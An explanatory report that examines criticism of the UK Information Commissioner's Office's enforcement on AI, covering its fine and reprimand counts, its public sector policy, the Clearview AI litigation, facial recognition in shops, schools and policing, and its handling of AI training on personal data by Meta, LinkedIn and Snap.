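# Criticisms of the UK Information Commissioner's Office enforcement record on AI

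## What can the UK data regulator do about AI, and does it rely on reprimands instead of fines?

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) enforced data protection law in the United Kingdom until 30 September 2026, when a board-led body, the Information Commission, took over its functions and powers. The main law is the UK GDPR, which the UK kept from EU law after Brexit and has since amended. It governs the use of personal data (information about an identifiable living person), whatever technology an organisation uses.

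The UK data regulator's remit reaches AI because AI systems often use personal data. Developers train large models on text and images from the web, much of it about real people. Facial recognition cameras measure the faces of people who walk past. Software that scores applicants for a council or an employer uses those applicants' records. Britain has no dedicated AI statute, so the data regulator is often the obvious public body to turn to for someone with a grievance about any of these uses.

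Critics say the ICO seldom acts. The most persistent are Open Rights Group, a digital rights campaign, and David Erdos, a Cambridge law professor who has worked through the ICO's annual reports. Big Brother Watch, a civil liberties group, and Foxglove, which campaigns on technology through the courts, have joined them in asking Parliament to investigate. Most of their evidence concerns leaked spreadsheets, lost files and late replies, not AI. It is still relevant because the same office, with the same powers and habits, decides whether to act against an AI developer.

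### From advice to fines

*ICO Alternative Annual Report* (Ohrvik-Stott, Killock and delli Santi, 2024), a critical review for Open Rights Group, describes the regulator's powers. The regulator can publish guidance, give advice, and warn an organisation that a planned use of data is likely to break the law. If the organisation has already broken the law, the regulator can issue a reprimand, a formal written finding that imposes no payment and no binding order. It can also issue an enforcement notice, which is a binding order to take or stop an action, such as deleting data. In urgent cases, the recipient has 24 hours to comply. A monetary penalty, or fine, can reach £17.5 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The regulator can also demand information, inspect how an organisation handles data, and prosecute individuals for a narrow range of offences.

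An enforcement notice may be a more serious threat to an AI developer than a fine. A rich company can pay a fine and carry on, but an order to stop using certain data could force it to withdraw a product.

Recipients can appeal against fines and enforcement notices, but not against reprimands. Appeals go to the First-tier Tribunal, then the Upper Tribunal, then the Court of Appeal, and can be very slow. The ICO fined TikTok £12.7 million in April 2023 over its use of young children's data. In a letter to the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, the ICO (2025) complained that a preliminary point in the case would not reach the Upper Tribunal until May 2026, and that the main issues would be heard later still. TikTok dropped its appeal and agreed to pay in September 2026, according to The News International's *TikTok drops appeal, agrees to pay £12.7m child data fine* (2026).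 Reprimands avoid such appeals, which is one reason to expect a cautious regulator to like them.

Whether the law allows so much caution is disputed. Erdos (2025), in *The UK Information Commissioner's Annual Report 2024/25*, relies on recital 148 in the law's explanatory preamble, which calls for penalties, including fines, for any infringement but allows a reprimand instead if the infringement is minor. The recital is decent evidence that the drafters intended reprimands for minor infringements, but it does not prove that the ICO acted unlawfully, because recitals guide courts in reading the law and create no duties by themselves.

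### The counts, year by year

Sources give different numbers of ICO fines and enforcement notices for the reporting year from April 2023 to March 2024. Erdos (2024) reports in *Does the Information Commissioner Empower You through Information and Action?* that the ICO's annual report gave three data protection fines and ten enforcement notices, while the enforcement database on its website showed two of each. Open Rights Group counted 23 fines, 23 enforcement notices and 37 reprimands.

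Most of the gap arises because Open Rights Group included penalties for nuisance calls, texts and emails, which fall under separate marketing rules. Its totals match the website's once those cases are included. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues attribute 20 of 21 private-sector fines to this kind of case, which leaves only TikTok's, but they report four private-sector fines under data protection law in their summary.

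Erdos needed several freedom of information requests to work out why the ICO's website and annual report differed. In February 2024 the ICO served materially identical notices on Serco Leisure, which runs leisure centres, and on eight associated bodies, over biometric monitoring of their staff. The annual report counted these as nine notices, while the website counted them as one case. The website's total for the year also left out a £7,500 fine against a YMCA charity, because the ICO issued it in March 2024 but filed it online under its April publication date, which fell in the next reporting year. Three is the right number of fines, since this one, £12.7 million for TikTok and £350,000 for the Ministry of Defence add up to the £13,057,500 in the annual report.

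The ICO's *Corrections and clarifications related to the 2023/24 Annual Report and Financial Statements* then raised the number of notices to 11, because another of its teams had issued one more, and the number of criminal cautions from five to seven. Having to correct these figures is awkward for a body that also enforces freedom of information law. But the disputes change little, because three fines and a handful of separate enforcement cases is a small number on any count.

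The ICO took less enforcement action in 2024/25. Erdos reports two UK GDPR fines, totalling £3.8 million, and no UK GDPR enforcement notices. Reprimands fell from 31 to 9 and investigations from 285 to 43. Regulators in Germany and Spain each issued more than 200 fines. The comparison is imperfect because Germany splits the work between federal and state authorities and a count of fines doesn't measure their size. Still, a hundredfold gap is hard to attribute to differences in method, and lack of staff is a poor excuse for an office with about 1,000 employees.

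In 2025/26, its last full year, the ICO issued eight UK GDPR fines, worth £32.4 million, and two enforcement notices, according to *The ICO at a turning point* by Bishop, Llewellyn and colleagues. Two cases, Reddit and the outsourcing company Capita, account for nearly nine-tenths of that total. Reprimands fell again, to seven, according to *Objective 1*, the enforcement chapter of the ICO's annual report. Bishop and colleagues, lawyers who advise companies on compliance, leave open whether the rise in fines reflects a change of policy or just several investigations ending in the same year. They also note that only 2% of the data breaches organisations reported led to a formal investigation, down from 3% in Erdos's figures for the year before.

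| Year | Who counted | Fines | Enforcement notices | Reprimands |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2023/24 | ICO, after corrections; reprimands from Erdos | 3 | 11 | 31 |
| 2023/24 | Erdos, from the ICO website in October 2024 | 2 | 2 | not given |
| 2023/24 | Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues, marketing cases included | 23 | 23 | 37 |
| 2024/25 | Erdos, from the annual report | 2 | 0 | 9 |
| 2025/26 | Bishop and colleagues; reprimands from the ICO | 8 | 2 | 7 |

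"Reprimands instead of fines" describes the earlier years better than the later ones. In a November 2025 letter, the ICO told the Commons committee that it had issued 77 reprimands in the first two years of its policy on public bodies, 54% more than in the two years before. It said 80% of them went to the public sector. By then, the yearly number had already dropped to nine. In 2025/26 the ICO issued more fines than reprimands. Critics can fairly say that it took few formal steps of any kind in the last two years.

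The ICO argues that its enforcement should be judged by whether organisations change, not by the number of sanctions. Its best example is online tracking. The ICO reports that 99% of the 1,000 most-visited UK websites passed its cookie checks by May 2026, after a campaign of warnings and talks, with preliminary enforcement notices for 20 sites that failed. Although these are the ICO's own checks, the result is real and large, and it came almost entirely without fines. But a believable threat of enforcement backed the warnings, and the ICO's treatment of public bodies raises the question of whether warnings work without one.

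### The public sector approach

In June 2022 the then Information Commissioner, John Edwards, began a two-year trial of what the ICO calls its public sector approach, under which it mostly reprimands public bodies and reduces or avoids fines. The policy matters for AI because police forces use facial recognition and government departments use automated decision-making. In the ICO's *Statement on the public sector approach* (2024), Edwards again argued that a fine on a hospital or a council comes out of the budget for public services, so the victims of a data breach suffer a second time.

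Local Government Lawyer's *Information watchdog to continue with its public sector approach* reports that the ICO fined public bodies £1.2 million during the trial, and estimated that the figure could have been £23.2 million without the policy. By that estimate, the policy cut fines by about 95%.

In 2021 the Ministry of Defence exposed the identities of 245 Afghans who were at risk from the Taliban. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues report that the ICO started from a fine of £1 million and reduced it because of the difficult circumstances of the evacuation and because the ministry was a public body. They give the final fine as £300,000, but it was £350,000, the only figure that fits the ICO's total for the year. The ICO also reduced its fine on the Police Service of Northern Ireland, which had leaked the data of 9,400 officers and staff. SCL's *ICO Annual Report 2024-25* (2025) puts that fine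 at £750,000.

Local Government Lawyer's *Information Commissioner to continue with revised public sector approach despite mixed responses* reports that Edwards reviewed the trial, decided that it was neither a "straightforward success or failure", and kept the policy. ICO's *Regulating for impact with our public sector approach* (2025) maintains that reprimands drive change and that publishing them puts an organisation's reputation at stake. It points to Scotland, where almost half of local authorities now answer at least 90% of people's requests for their own data properly, though more than half do not. The ICO's audit figures are stronger, but they are evidence that audits help and show little about whether reprimands do. The ICO says that it made 1,981 recommendations to 80 public bodies from April 2023, that the bodies accepted over 95% of them at least in part, and that over 98% of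 those accepted were complete or in progress when auditors checked back.

The argument about budgets also has a gap, because it applies only to fines. An enforcement notice orders a public body to fix something without penalising it. Edwards had said that the trial would bring more use of such notices, but there were none in 2024/25. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues add that the ICO fined the YMCA even though fining a charity harms its users in the same way. In June 2025 the ICO also fined the Scottish charity Birthlink £18,000 for destroying adoption-related records.

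Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues think reprimands have not deterred breaches, and they cite several cases of uneven strength. They describe West Midlands Police as a repeat offender. Between 2020 and 2022 the force mixed up the records of a crime victim and a suspect, went to the wrong address over a serious safeguarding concern, and visited the wrong child's school. These were bad mistakes and the force was slow to correct them, but the ICO did not issue the reprimand until 2024, so they are not evidence that it failed to deter anyone. The Ministry of Defence is no better as an example, because the later breach that the review cites followed a fine.

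The backlogs are more persuasive. Plymouth City Council, Devon and Cornwall Police and Dorset Police had been late since 2018 in answering people's requests for their own data. The ICO pressed them for six years and then sent each a "final reprimand". By then, a third of the requests to Devon and Cornwall Police were more than seven months late. The ICO could have issued an enforcement notice at any point. Open Rights Group wants Parliament to limit the ICO to one reprimand per organisation, followed by stronger action, and this seems reasonable given the backlogs.

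### The Afghan breach and the letter to Parliament

A second, much larger leak of Afghan data turned these complaints into a campaign. According to the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Data security across government*, a Ministry of Defence official emailed a spreadsheet to an outside contact in February 2022 without realising that it held details of 18,700 Afghans applying to move to Britain. The leak put up to 100,000 people at risk, counting family members, and a court injunction kept it secret until July 2025.

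The ICO opened no formal investigation. It called the leak a one-off failure to follow the usual checks, but the BBC obtained documents showing 49 separate breaches at the ministry in four years, according to The Record's *UK privacy regulator has seen ‘collapse in enforcement activity,’ rights coalition says*. Edwards told the Commons committee that the ministry's secrecy restrictions had limited the notes his staff could take about their decision. Those restrictions account for the limited notes more than for the decision not to investigate. Erdos recalls that when Edwards fined the ministry over the smaller leak in December 2023, he spoke of the need to apply the law's full sanctions where a breach puts lives at risk.

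On 21 November 2025, 73 organisations and individuals asked the committee to open an inquiry into the ICO. In their letter, Open Rights Group's *Information Commissioner’s Performance* (2025), they described a "collapse in enforcement activity" and a "strong correlation" between the lack of formal action and a surge in data breaches. Their figures come from the ICO's own review, which found that after the public sector approach began, the average number of reported breaches rose by 11% and complaints about public bodies by 8%, with a rise of 21% in the justice sector.

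These figures are not enough to support that conclusion, because other things changed between the two periods they compare, including the volume of cyberattacks. The policy also encouraged public bodies to talk to the ICO early, which alone could lead them to report more breaches. A better test would compare public bodies with private companies over the same years, since the policy covered only public bodies, but the signatories do not make that comparison. Later figures do not support their argument either. In 2025/26 the value of UK GDPR fines rose more than eightfold, yet Bishop and colleagues report that data protection complaints to the ICO nearly doubled, to 76,743. If the explanation is that organisations take years to respond to enforcement, then an 8% rise soon after a change of policy is not good evidence of its effect.

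The claim that enforcement collapsed is much better supported, because it concerns what the ICO itself did. The Record reports that the ICO investigated more than 99% of the 605 ransomware attacks reported to it in 2019 and 2020, but 87 of 1,253, or about 7%, in 2023. The number of attacks had grown greatly, so some fall in the rate was likely with the same staff, but the number of investigations also fell.

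The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Correspondence from Chair to Open Rights Group* (2025) records that its chair, Chi Onwurah, replied to the signatories on 26 November. They had asked for an inquiry into the regulator, but the inquiry the committee ran from that week until April 2026 was into data security across government, with ministers as witnesses in February. During 2026, a group of 20 organisations and experts wrote to the committee again, in Open Rights Group's *Open letter for an investigation into the ICO over eVisas*, about the government's faulty digital immigration records.

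### The Reddit fine, and how many cases concerned AI

The best evidence against the critics is the ICO's £14.47 million fine against Reddit in February 2026. The regulator found that Reddit had no robust way of checking users' ages, and so had no lawful basis for using the data of children under 13. Earlier that month it had fined MediaLab, which owns the image-sharing site Imgur, £247,590 for similar failings. Reddit appealed, then withdrew its appeal in December 2026 while still disagreeing with the decision (Smalley, 2026, *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*).

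The withdrawal matters because a fine under appeal may never be paid. Of the £33.8 million in fines that the ICO issued in 2025/26, including those in marketing cases, £18.3 million was still under appeal in July 2026, according to MLex's *UK regulator issued nearly £34m in data protection fines in 2025-2026* (2026). Reddit accounted for most of that. TikTok conceded in September, so the regulator has now won its two largest children's cases. These cases show that it does sometimes fine big technology companies.

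Both cases concerned children's accounts and age checks, not AI. In March 2025 the ICO opened an investigation that comes closer to AI, into how TikTok uses teenagers' data to recommend videos to them. TikTok appealed against the ICO's demand for information, and by November 2025 the tribunal had put that appeal on hold until the dispute over the older fine was settled.

From April 2023 to March 2026 the ICO issued 13 UK GDPR fines. Erdos, SCL and the ICO's own chapter between them identify 12, none of which concerned an AI system. Those 12 were for cyberattacks, leaks, destroyed records, Police Scotland's search of a phone, and children's data. The remaining fine was roughly £60,000. The most recent known fine over AI was in 2022, when the ICO fined Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, £7.5 million and ordered it to delete data.

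Enforcement notices add only the Serco Leisure case, in which the ICO ordered the company and its partners to stop using facial recognition and fingerprint scans to monitor staff. The ICO's chapter does not describe the subjects of its two notices from 2025/26. Excluding those, the ICO's AI enforcement record since 2022 consists of one fine and two sets of orders. All concerned biometric systems, and none was against a developer of foundation models, the large, general-purpose AI models that underlie today's chatbots.

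## What do Clearview and other facial recognition cases show?

In 2022, the ICO fined Clearview AI, a New York company that sells a search engine for faces. More than four years later, the case is still in the courts.

Clearview's software copies photographs from public web pages and discards those without a face. According to the First-tier Tribunal's *Clearview AI Inc v The Information Commissioner* (2023), an algorithm then turns each face into a list of numbers, called a vector, and stores similar vectors close together. A customer, typically a police force, uploads a photograph of someone it wants to identify. The system compares vectors and returns up to 120 similar faces, each with a link to the page it came from. An investigator can often use those pages to work out the person's name, job, friends and whereabouts. By October 2022 the database held over 20 billion images and was growing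 by about 75 million a day. British police and other public bodies ran 721 searches during a trial in 2019 and 2020, but Clearview has not offered them the service since.

In November 2021 the ICO announced that it provisionally intended to fine Clearview AI just over £17 million, according to Privacy International's *Victory! The ICO provisionally issues £17 million fine against facial recognition company* (2021). In May 2022 it fined the company £7,552,800, less than half that amount. The ICO reduced the fine after considering Clearview's representations, according to Simmons & Simmons' *UK Information Commissioner’s Office (ICO) fines Clearview AI £7.5m* (2022).

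When it announced the fine, the ICO (2022) said that Clearview had no lawful reason to collect people's images, did not tell people it was collecting them, and had no process to stop the data being kept forever. When people asked whether they were in the database, the company asked them for more photographs. The ICO also ordered Clearview to delete UK residents' data and stop collecting it.

In the Clearview case, at least, the ICO acted without waiting for the public to complain. The First-tier Tribunal noted that regulators elsewhere in Europe acted because of individual complaints and that the ICO did not. The campaign group Privacy International had, however, pressed the ICO to act.

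### Does UK law reach Clearview?

Clearview appealed, arguing among other things that UK law did not apply to it. The First-tier Tribunal considered that question first and did not address whether Clearview had broken the law. Whether UK law applies depends on two tests.

Territorial scope concerns where the people are. A company with no base in the UK must still obey the UK GDPR if its use of personal data is "related to" monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. Material scope concerns the kind of activity. The law excludes some activities, such as national security, wherever they happen, because the EU law it derives from never covered them.

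In October 2023 the First-tier Tribunal decided that Clearview met the territorial test because its work was related to its customers' monitoring of people. The tribunal found that customers monitor people when, for instance, they use search results to find out where a suspect will be, and that they could not do this without Clearview's database. It found that Clearview did not monitor people itself, because sorting faces by similarity is "an automated, mathematical exercise" that reveals nothing about behaviour.

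The ICO lost on material scope. Clearview's general counsel testified that all its clients were outside the UK and the EU and worked in law enforcement or national security. The tribunal reasoned that one state does not regulate another, and that Clearview's processing was part of those foreign states' activities. It therefore concluded that the ICO had no power to issue the fine or the order.

Two years later the Upper Tribunal reversed this. According to its official summary, *The Information Commissioner's Office v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), the tribunal accepted neither side's reading of the exclusion and held that it covers only activities that EU member states kept for themselves. As Ashfords' *The extra-territorial reach of the UK GDPR* (2026) explains, Clearview is a private company, and selling to the police does not turn its own processing into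 a state activity.

The Upper Tribunal also took a broader view of monitoring, under which Clearview itself monitors people, whatever its customers do with the results. It compared Clearview's system to CCTV, which monitors people from the moment it starts recording, whether or not anyone watches the footage. Clearview gathers pictures of the same person from different times and places, and some show the person drinking, smoking or at a sports match.

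The ICO won on three of its four grounds of appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). But the Upper Tribunal did not decide whether Clearview had broken the law or whether the fine should stand, as RPC's *US-based Clearview AI is caught by the reach of UK data protection* (2026) stresses. It sent those questions back to the First-tier Tribunal.

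The Clearview case remains unresolved because the company obtained permission in December 2025 to go to the Court of Appeal. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports a three-day hearing from 19 October 2026, with the Information Commission now defending the ICO's decision. The court had published no judgment by early December 2026.

Clearview must win two arguments to succeed in the appeal, according to Privacy International, which has intervened on the regulator's side. It must persuade the court that it does no monitoring of its own, because a company that does is subject to the law whoever its customers are. It must also show either that its work is unrelated to its customers' monitoring or that serving foreign states exempts it. If the regulator wins, the case returns to the First-tier Tribunal for argument on the merits, which has not yet begun.

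### What the 2023 defeat says about the ICO

Open Rights Group blamed the ICO for losing the Clearview case in 2023. Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues called the defeat "self-inflicted" because the ICO had accepted that foreign governments fall outside UK data protection law. The Upper Tribunal's ruling greatly weakens this criticism. The ICO had conceded only that a foreign government's own use of data is exempt. The First-tier Tribunal extended the exemption to a private supplier, which the Upper Tribunal held was an error of law.

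A better criticism is that the ICO presented too little evidence. It called no witnesses at the 2022 hearing and offered nothing to contradict Clearview's account of its clients, although some of them were private contractors. The Upper Tribunal later said that the findings about those clients "lacked specificity". The ICO might have won the first time if it had investigated them more closely. If the Court of Appeal sides with Clearview, critics will again argue that the ICO misread the law.

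Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues also argue that defeats in court have made the ICO cautious. They cite three embarrassments besides Clearview:

- In 2020 the ICO cut its planned fine on British Airways to £20 million after the airline contested it.
- In 2023 the First-tier Tribunal struck down parts of an enforcement notice against Experian, a credit reference agency, and found that the ICO had "fundamentally misunderstood" the results of what the company did with people's data. The ICO appealed and lost.
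- In November 2023 it apologised to Alison Rose, the former head of NatWest, for wrongly stating that she had breached the law.

The argument is plausible, but it rests on the order of events. The review does not cite any internal document or former official to show that the ICO dropped a case for fear of losing it. Some of the timing also counts against the argument. The ICO proposed a £17 million fine for Clearview a year after its British Airways climbdown, and it issued binding orders over facial recognition within four months of its Clearview defeat. It also appealed against that defeat, and Clearview's lawyer called the appeal "meritless", according to Biometric Update's *UK tribunal reinstates fine against Clearview AI, clarifies GDPR scope*.

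There is better evidence that the ICO now tries to avoid litigation. Slaughter and May's *London calling* points to the ICO's settlements with Capita and the software supplier Advanced, and calls its wish to avoid such resource-intensive appeals unsurprising. A settlement still produces a fine, so this kind of caution differs from inaction. But the ICO can settle only with companies that are willing, and Clearview has fought at every stage.

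### Has anyone made Clearview pay?

Critics have their strongest case on the outcome, since there is no sign that Clearview has paid any of the fine or deleted any data under the order. Burt (2026), in *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*, reports that in October 2026 the company was still arguing that a deletion order could end its business. That argument would make little sense if it had already complied.

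An appeal normally suspends both a fine and an enforcement notice, so Clearview is not defying the law by waiting. The ICO did not cause most of the delay. The First-tier Tribunal took almost eleven months after its hearing to give a decision, and apologised for the delay. The ICO then had to wait until January 2025 for permission to appeal, according to 11KBW's *Upper Tribunal hands down Clearview v ICO judgment*.

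Even a final victory for the ICO might not remove British faces from the database. Clearview cannot tell where the people in its pictures live, and in early 2022 it estimated that only 2% of the images carried location data. Under a legal settlement in Illinois, it blocked photographs tagged as taken there and stopped making vectors from sites with words like "Chicago" in their addresses. Similar filters would catch some UK pictures but miss most, and the ICO would find it hard to check how well they worked.

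European regulators imposed larger fines but have had no more success in collecting them. France, Italy and Greece each fined Clearview €20 million in 2022, and the Netherlands added €30.5 million in 2024. 5 Essex Chambers' *The Data Brief* reported after the 2023 ruling that the European authorities were struggling to enforce their decisions. Shoosmiths' *Should Clearview AI escape ICO punishment in the UK?* said of the British fine that "everyone knew this fine was never going to be enforced."

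Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues hold it against the ICO that no European penalty against Clearview had been overturned when they wrote in 2024. This is weak evidence, because a company with no staff or assets in a country can ignore a fine there. The Dutch authority said that Clearview had not objected to its decision. Clearview did contest the ICO's fine, which is unusual, and the case has so far produced a ruling that lower tribunals must follow on when UK law covers foreign companies that scrape personal data. That ruling may prove more useful than the £7.5 million fine, but it does little for people whose faces are in Clearview's database.

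### Shops, leisure centres and a school

These difficulties don't arise when the organisation using facial recognition is in Britain, because the ICO can inspect it and enforce a fine or an order in the British courts.

Facewatch, a British company, supplies shops with cameras that compare every customer's face with a watchlist of people suspected of theft or violence, and alert staff to a match. In July 2022 Big Brother Watch complained to the ICO about Facewatch and Southern Co-op, which used the system in some of its shops. Big Brother Watch argued that scanning every customer was disproportionate, and that shops were putting people on secret watchlists without due process.

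The ICO closed the Facewatch case in March 2023 without formal action. After the ICO raised concerns, the company had agreed to focus on repeat or serious offenders, appoint a data protection officer and keep vulnerable people off the list. With those changes made or under way, the ICO concluded that Facewatch had a legitimate purpose in detecting and preventing crime.

The changes were worth having, and the ICO got them faster than it could have through the tribunals. But they were not part of a binding order, so the ICO would have to start again if Facewatch or its customers went back to their earlier practices. In 2025 a woman in Manchester was thrown out of two shops after a Facewatch entry wrongly listed her as having stolen toilet rolls. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but a single alleged theft of toilet rolls is hard to reconcile with a watchlist of repeat or serious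 offenders. Better face-matching software would not have prevented the mistake.

The ICO was much firmer with Serco Leisure. More than 2,000 people at 38 leisure centres had to scan their faces or fingerprints to record their hours. In February 2024 the ICO found that Serco had not shown why it needed this when staff could use cards or fobs. The company had not offered staff a clear alternative, and few employees feel free to refuse an employer. The ICO ordered Serco and its partners to stop the scans and gave them three months to destroy any biometric data they had no legal duty to keep, but it did not fine them.

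The Serco case is the best example of what an enforcement notice can do. The notice ended the scanning of staff for attendance at every site and showed other employers what the ICO would not accept. The same reasoning could apply to shops, since customers have little more choice about facial recognition cameras than employees have about scanners at work. The ICO distinguishes the two by purpose, because a shop can argue that nothing less intrusive would catch known thieves, whereas Serco only needed to know who had turned up for work.

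The ICO reprimanded Chelmer Valley High School in Essex in July 2024. The school had begun using facial recognition for canteen payments in March 2023 without first assessing the risks to its roughly 1,200 pupils. It wrote to parents and treated silence as consent, although the law requires active consent and most of the pupils were old enough to decide for themselves. The school had stopped relying on assumed consent by November 2023, so a binding order would have had less to correct.

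Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues describe the reprimand over facial recognition in a school canteen as almost the only action the ICO had taken over AI in the public sector. That is a fair criticism of the ICO's priorities, because using the technology in a canteen is minor compared with police use.

### Police

Police forces use facial recognition in two main ways. Live systems scan people in the street and compare them with a watchlist. Retrospective systems compare an existing picture, such as one from a doorbell camera, with millions of custody photographs.

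Ohrvik-Stott and colleagues complain that the ICO has never sanctioned a police force over live facial recognition, even though a British court had found it unlawful. They contrast this with Italy, where the data protection authority ordered police and local authorities to stop using it until the government had passed a legal framework. The comparison with Italy is fair, but they overstate the British ruling. In 2020 the Court of Appeal found that South Wales Police had acted unlawfully because its policies gave officers too much discretion over whom to look for and where, its assessment of the privacy risks was inadequate, and it had not done enough to check the software for bias. The court did not ban the technology, and forces that rewrote their policies could continue using it.

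The ICO has preferred to audit police use of facial recognition. In August 2025 it published a largely favourable audit of the technology's use by South Wales Police and Gwent Police. Such audits check whether a force has proper policies, trained staff and human review of matches. These safeguards matter, but a force can have all of them and still use software that makes more mistakes with some groups than others.

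That problem came to light in December 2025, when the Home Office published tests of the software that police use to search custody photographs. At one of the settings tested, the software wrongly returned a match in 0.04% of searches for white people, 4% for Asian people and 5.5% for black people. A false match does not lead automatically to an arrest, because officers are supposed to check each result. But at that setting, a search for a black person was more than 100 times as likely as a search for a white person to show officers an innocent person as a match.

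The ICO said that nobody had told it about the bias, despite its regular contact with the Home Office and the police, and asked the Home Office for urgent clarity. Its complaint was justified, but it also supports the critics, because the ICO had the power to demand test results from both and did not need to wait for someone to volunteer them. Bias in facial recognition had been a well-known risk since at least the South Wales ruling five years earlier.

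## Has the regulator been soft on personal data used to train AI?

Developers of foundation models get much of their training data by scraping, which means copying it from the open web with automated tools. Social network companies can also use their own members' posts. In both cases the UK GDPR requires a lawful basis, which is one of a short list of justifications for using personal data. Consent is one, but most developers rely on "legitimate interests", which lets them use the data without asking people first.

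A developer that relies on legitimate interests must pass a three-part test. It must have a legitimate purpose, it must need the personal data for that purpose, and people's rights and interests must not outweigh its own. People can also object, and the developer must then stop using their data unless it can show compelling reasons to continue.

In 2024 the ICO consulted on how these rules apply to generative AI. It decided that legitimate interests was likely to be the only lawful basis for scraped data, according to the law firm EM Law (2026). A company that copies billions of web pages has no practical way to get consent from everyone who appears on them. But the ICO did not make the test easy to pass. Developers must show a "specific and clear interest", and general commercial or social benefits are unlikely to be enough, according to Stevens & Bolton, another law firm. The ICO's *Response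 to the consultation series on generative AI* (2024) also raised the option of licensing data from publishers, which makes it harder to argue that scraping is necessary.

### Objecting after training is usually too late

A developer can easily honour an objection before training by leaving the person's data out. Training adjusts billions of numbers inside the model, and each number reflects many documents, so afterwards there is no single record to delete.

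The ICO's *Engineering individual rights into generative AI models*, part of its December 2024 response, records developers' argument that retraining a model to remove one person's influence was impractical or impossible. Researchers have proposed "machine unlearning", which tries to remove that influence without retraining from scratch, but most respondents who mentioned it described it as theoretical. Developers preferred output filters, which stop a finished model from repeating certain information. Civil society groups replied that users can trick a model into bypassing its filters, and that a developer unable to respect people's rights is acting unlawfully.

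The ICO agreed with the civil society groups more than its enforcement record might lead one to expect. It said that filters may not be enough, because they leave the data in the model. The industry had given it no "clear and verifiable evidence" of practical ways for people to exercise their rights. It warned that a developer without effective tools for this may be using personal data unlawfully.

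The ICO was also unhappy about how little developers told the public. Some had argued that a notice mentioning "publicly-accessible information" was enough. In *Generative AI developers, it’s time to tell people how you’re using their information* (2024), Stephen Almond, then the ICO's executive director of regulatory risk, reported "a serious lack of transparency" about training data. According to Slaughter and May's *ICO Gen AI consultation response*, Almond also said the ICO would now focus on "organisations that are not doing enough".

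### Snap, Meta and LinkedIn

By then the ICO had dealt with three large companies over generative AI. Only Snap, which owns the messaging app Snapchat, had faced a public threat of formal enforcement.

Snap launched a chatbot called My AI in 2023, using technology from OpenAI. That October the ICO issued a preliminary enforcement notice after provisionally finding that Snap had not properly assessed the risks to users, including children aged 13 to 17, before the launch. A final notice could have forced Snap to withdraw My AI in the UK. Snap rewrote its risk assessment, and in May 2024 the ICO closed the case without a sanction, satisfied that the new version complied with the law. The case was more about the chatbot's users than its training data, but it is a good example of an enforcement threat that worked. The drawback was that Snap kept My AI running throughout.

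The dispute with Meta began at the end of May 2024, when the company emailed Facebook and Instagram users in the UK about a new privacy policy, under which it would rely on legitimate interests to use their information for AI from 26 June. The privacy group None of Your Business filed complaints in 11 EU countries, and in June Meta paused its plans in both the EU and the UK. The ICO said that Meta had responded to its request, and Open Rights Group credited the European complaints, but both probably contributed.

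Five Open Rights Group staff members complained to the ICO about Meta in July. *Complaint to the ICO about Meta* (Open Rights Group, 2024) alleges breaches of more than ten provisions of the UK GDPR, including those on lawful basis, transparency, deletion and the right to object. One concern was that Meta had told users they could object but had not committed to honouring objections as a matter of course.

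Meta announced in September 2024 that it would go ahead with training AI on UK users' data. It would still rely on legitimate interests and use only adults' accounts, according to Lewis Silkin's *Meta pushes forward using personal data for AI training*. The ICO said that Meta had made it simpler to object and given users longer to do so. It added that it had not approved the plan and that Meta was responsible for showing that it complied. In *ICO fails UK Meta users and allows social media giant to resume*, Open Rights Group objected that the plan now covered comments as well as posts, images and videos, and asked why the ICO would not issue a binding order.

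The complaint achieved little. The ICO (2024) replied on 25 September that it had "taken note" of the complaint to inform its work, and later closed it. Open Rights Group's *ICO’s failure to enforce is putting the public at risk* says that the regulator said only that it had "engaged" with Meta, and refused to share details. Someone else made a freedom of information request for the ICO's correspondence with Meta from May to September 2024, including minutes of meetings. The ICO withheld it, according to its disclosure log entry, *IC-333139-W2M2* (2024).

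A regulator may have good reason to keep such talks private, since companies speak more freely when they don't expect publication. But the secrecy weakens the ICO's defence of its methods, because without the correspondence outsiders can't tell which changes Meta made because of the ICO and which it would have made anyway.

LinkedIn, Microsoft's professional network, followed a similar course. In September 2024 its members discovered a setting, on by default, that allowed it to train AI on their data. LinkedIn suspended the training in the UK after the ICO raised concerns. RPC's *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training* predicted that the training would probably restart in an altered form after further talks. It did restart in November 2025, with LinkedIn relying on legitimate interests and letting members opt out.

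Meta's pause lasted about three months and LinkedIn's more than a year. Both pauses came quickly, and users gained more warning and, in Meta's case, an easier way to object. These gains are useful because an objection is most effective before training starts. But neither company had to change its lawful basis, and both still use the data of users who don't object.

### The case for consent

Open Rights Group thinks companies should have to ask people for consent before training AI on their data. Its legal and policy officer, Mariano delli Santi (2025), made the case to MPs in *DUA Bill* in February 2025, while Parliament was debating what became the DUA Act. He argued that a purely commercial interest is too weak to justify a practice so risky to people's rights. He also rejected the claim that training without consent helps the economy. In his view, it moves wealth from the public to large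 technology companies, much as training on copyrighted work takes wealth from artists.

His amendment would have barred developers from relying on legitimate interests to build an AI model unless they released all its components free of charge, including the datasets, code and parameters. In practice, commercial developers would have needed consent. The Act passed in June 2025 without this change.

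The case for requiring consent is persuasive for social networks. Meta and LinkedIn know who their members are and already write to them about policy changes, so they could ask for permission in the same message. Developers who scrape the web cannot ask millions of strangers, so a consent rule would come close to banning them from training commercial models on personal data. Some campaigners would welcome that, but Parliament would have to accept that many AI products might leave the UK.

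The amendment also had a drafting flaw. It would have let a developer keep relying on legitimate interests only if the developer published its training data for anyone to use and share. If that data contained people's names, photographs or medical histories, the developer would have gained the exemption by spreading them further. Other parts of the law might have prevented this, but a privacy amendment should not depend on them.

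Delli Santi also accused the ICO of a "tolerant attitude" towards AI companies, in contrast to EU regulators, and of presenting its approach as a contribution to economic growth. His European examples were Meta, which had to suspend its plans, and the social network X, which, to avoid legal action, undertook to suspend its use of EU residents' data for AI.

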